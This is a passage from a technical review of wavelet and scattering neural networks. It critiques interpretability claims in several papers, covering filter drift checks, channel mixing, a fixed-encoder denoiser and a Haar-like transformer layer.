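Zhang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned filters with filters from randomly initialized networks that had moved equally far. The fine-tuned filters had a smaller mismatch, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the resemblance to wavelets is not merely a result of having moved less. The comparison does not justify this conclusion, because the random filters started far from any Morlet wavelet, whereas a filter that starts as a Morlet wavelet and moves by a distance $r$ can never be further than $r$ from the nearest one.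 A better control would alter Morlet wavelets at random by the same distance and measure their mismatch.

The third check concerns the whole set of filters, which has to cover different scales and orientations. If training turned all four orientations to the horizontal, every filter could still pass the first two checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the orientation, frequency and width of each fitted wavelet with those of its initial counterpart. With the strongest penalty, these values hardly changed. Without a penalty, they shifted much more on DTD, MINC-2500 and SuroTex, but on EuroSAT they moved little whatever the penalty. The check matches filters by similarity, not position, so two filters that swapped orientations would show no drift, even though the features computed from them would have swapped meanings.

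Filters that change little in training did not necessarily suit the task from the start. In *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) trained sets of 40 audio filters to detect speech and to identify birds, using four sets of starting filters, including a deliberately poor random one. The filters mostly changed little, even where other filters would have worked better. In speech detection, the final score was 0.807 with the random start and 0.862 with the best start, where 1 is perfect. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the training method. Training also favoured small changes in the texture networks, because the filters' learning rate was at most a fifth of the classifier's.

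### When every filter is still a wavelet

On the full EuroSAT, fine-tuning without a penalty raised accuracy from 87.1 to 94.5 percent, although the fitted wavelets barely changed. The mixing filters may explain much of this gain, because each output in the EuroSAT network could draw on 27 channels, compared with three in the other networks. Zhang and colleagues do not report training only the wavelets or only the mixing filters, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

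Mixing channels can change what a feature measures even if every filter remains an exact wavelet. Suppose the contrast of a woven cloth rises and falls across the image, so that the envelopes of its horizontal and vertical threads are both $1+0.5\cos(kx)$. A second wavelet tuned to $k$ responds to either envelope, and we can read the result as variation in contrast. If training then adds the vertical channel to the horizontal one through the same wavelet with its sign reversed, the two responses cancel and the feature is zero for this cloth. The feature now measures how differently the two sets of threads vary in contrast.

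The wavelets in ScatNet B.A. never change, so they would pass all three checks perfectly, but its learned combinations of channels no longer correspond to single paths.

The checks thus support a claim about filters, but they do not show that a feature tracks a named quantity, such as stripe spacing or surface roughness. Zhang and colleagues write that the trained network "roughly retains" the interpretation of the initial one, but that interpretation consisted of paths and statistics, not named quantities. One could run a recovery test by generating textures with known stripe spacing and contrast, then comparing how the features depend on these parameters before and after training.

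### A fixed encoder and a heatmap of learned coefficients

In *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions*, Marrakchi and Matei avoid the problem of changing filters by keeping the encoder fixed. Their network removes noise from photographs. The encoder applies Morlet wavelets, and a trained decoder turns the results into a clean image. They interpret only the encoder's features, which they read as energy, and call the decoder "not analytically interpretable".

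Reading the features as energy explains little about how the network cleans an image. The decoder receives both the size and the phase of each wavelet output. Moving the phases to random positions lowered the image quality by 1.26 decibels, while doing the same to the sizes lowered it by 0.25. The decoder therefore depends more on the phases, which this reading leaves out. The decoder also contains gates that Marrakchi and Matei designed to pick out important places in the image, but after training the gates multiplied every place by almost the same number.

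Marrakchi and Matei's network reached 27.4 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the clean image. DnCNN, a trained network, reached 29.3, and a network with learned wavelets reached 29.6. They attribute the gap of about 2 decibels to their network being interpretable, which probably overestimates the effect. Using two scales instead of three gained half a decibel. BM3D, a 2007 method that needs no training, reached 28.6.

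Kiruluta, Burity and Williams (2025), in *Learnable Multi-Scale Wavelet Transformer*, make a looser claim about a translation network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, normally compares every word with every other. Theirs combines neighbouring words in pairs. If $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of numbers that represent two words, it computes

$$a=\alpha\odot x+\beta\odot x',\qquad d=\gamma\odot x+\delta\odot x',$$

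where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ start near $1/\sqrt2$ and $\delta$ near $-1/\sqrt2$, which makes $a$ a scaled sum and $d$ a scaled difference. Nothing keeps the weights there during training. The layer also has no modulus, so this is not a scattering network.

Kiruluta and colleagues present a heatmap of the learned coefficients $d$ for one sentence as evidence of interpretability. They take its bands and waves as a sign that the network learns meaningful features at several scales. They also suggest that the waves may come from the numbers that mark each word's place in the sentence. Coarser coefficients would vary more slowly along the sentence even without training, because each covers more words. They don't compare the heatmap with one from an untrained network or a fixed Haar transform, and they leave any link between its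 patterns and features of language for later research.

The translation results are firmer. The network scored 27.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.8 for a standard transformer, and it trained 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. A Haar-like layer can replace the usual comparison of words with a small loss in quality. It would be easy to check whether the trained layer still resembles a Haar transform, because $\gamma+\delta$ is zero wherever the layer still computes a plain difference.
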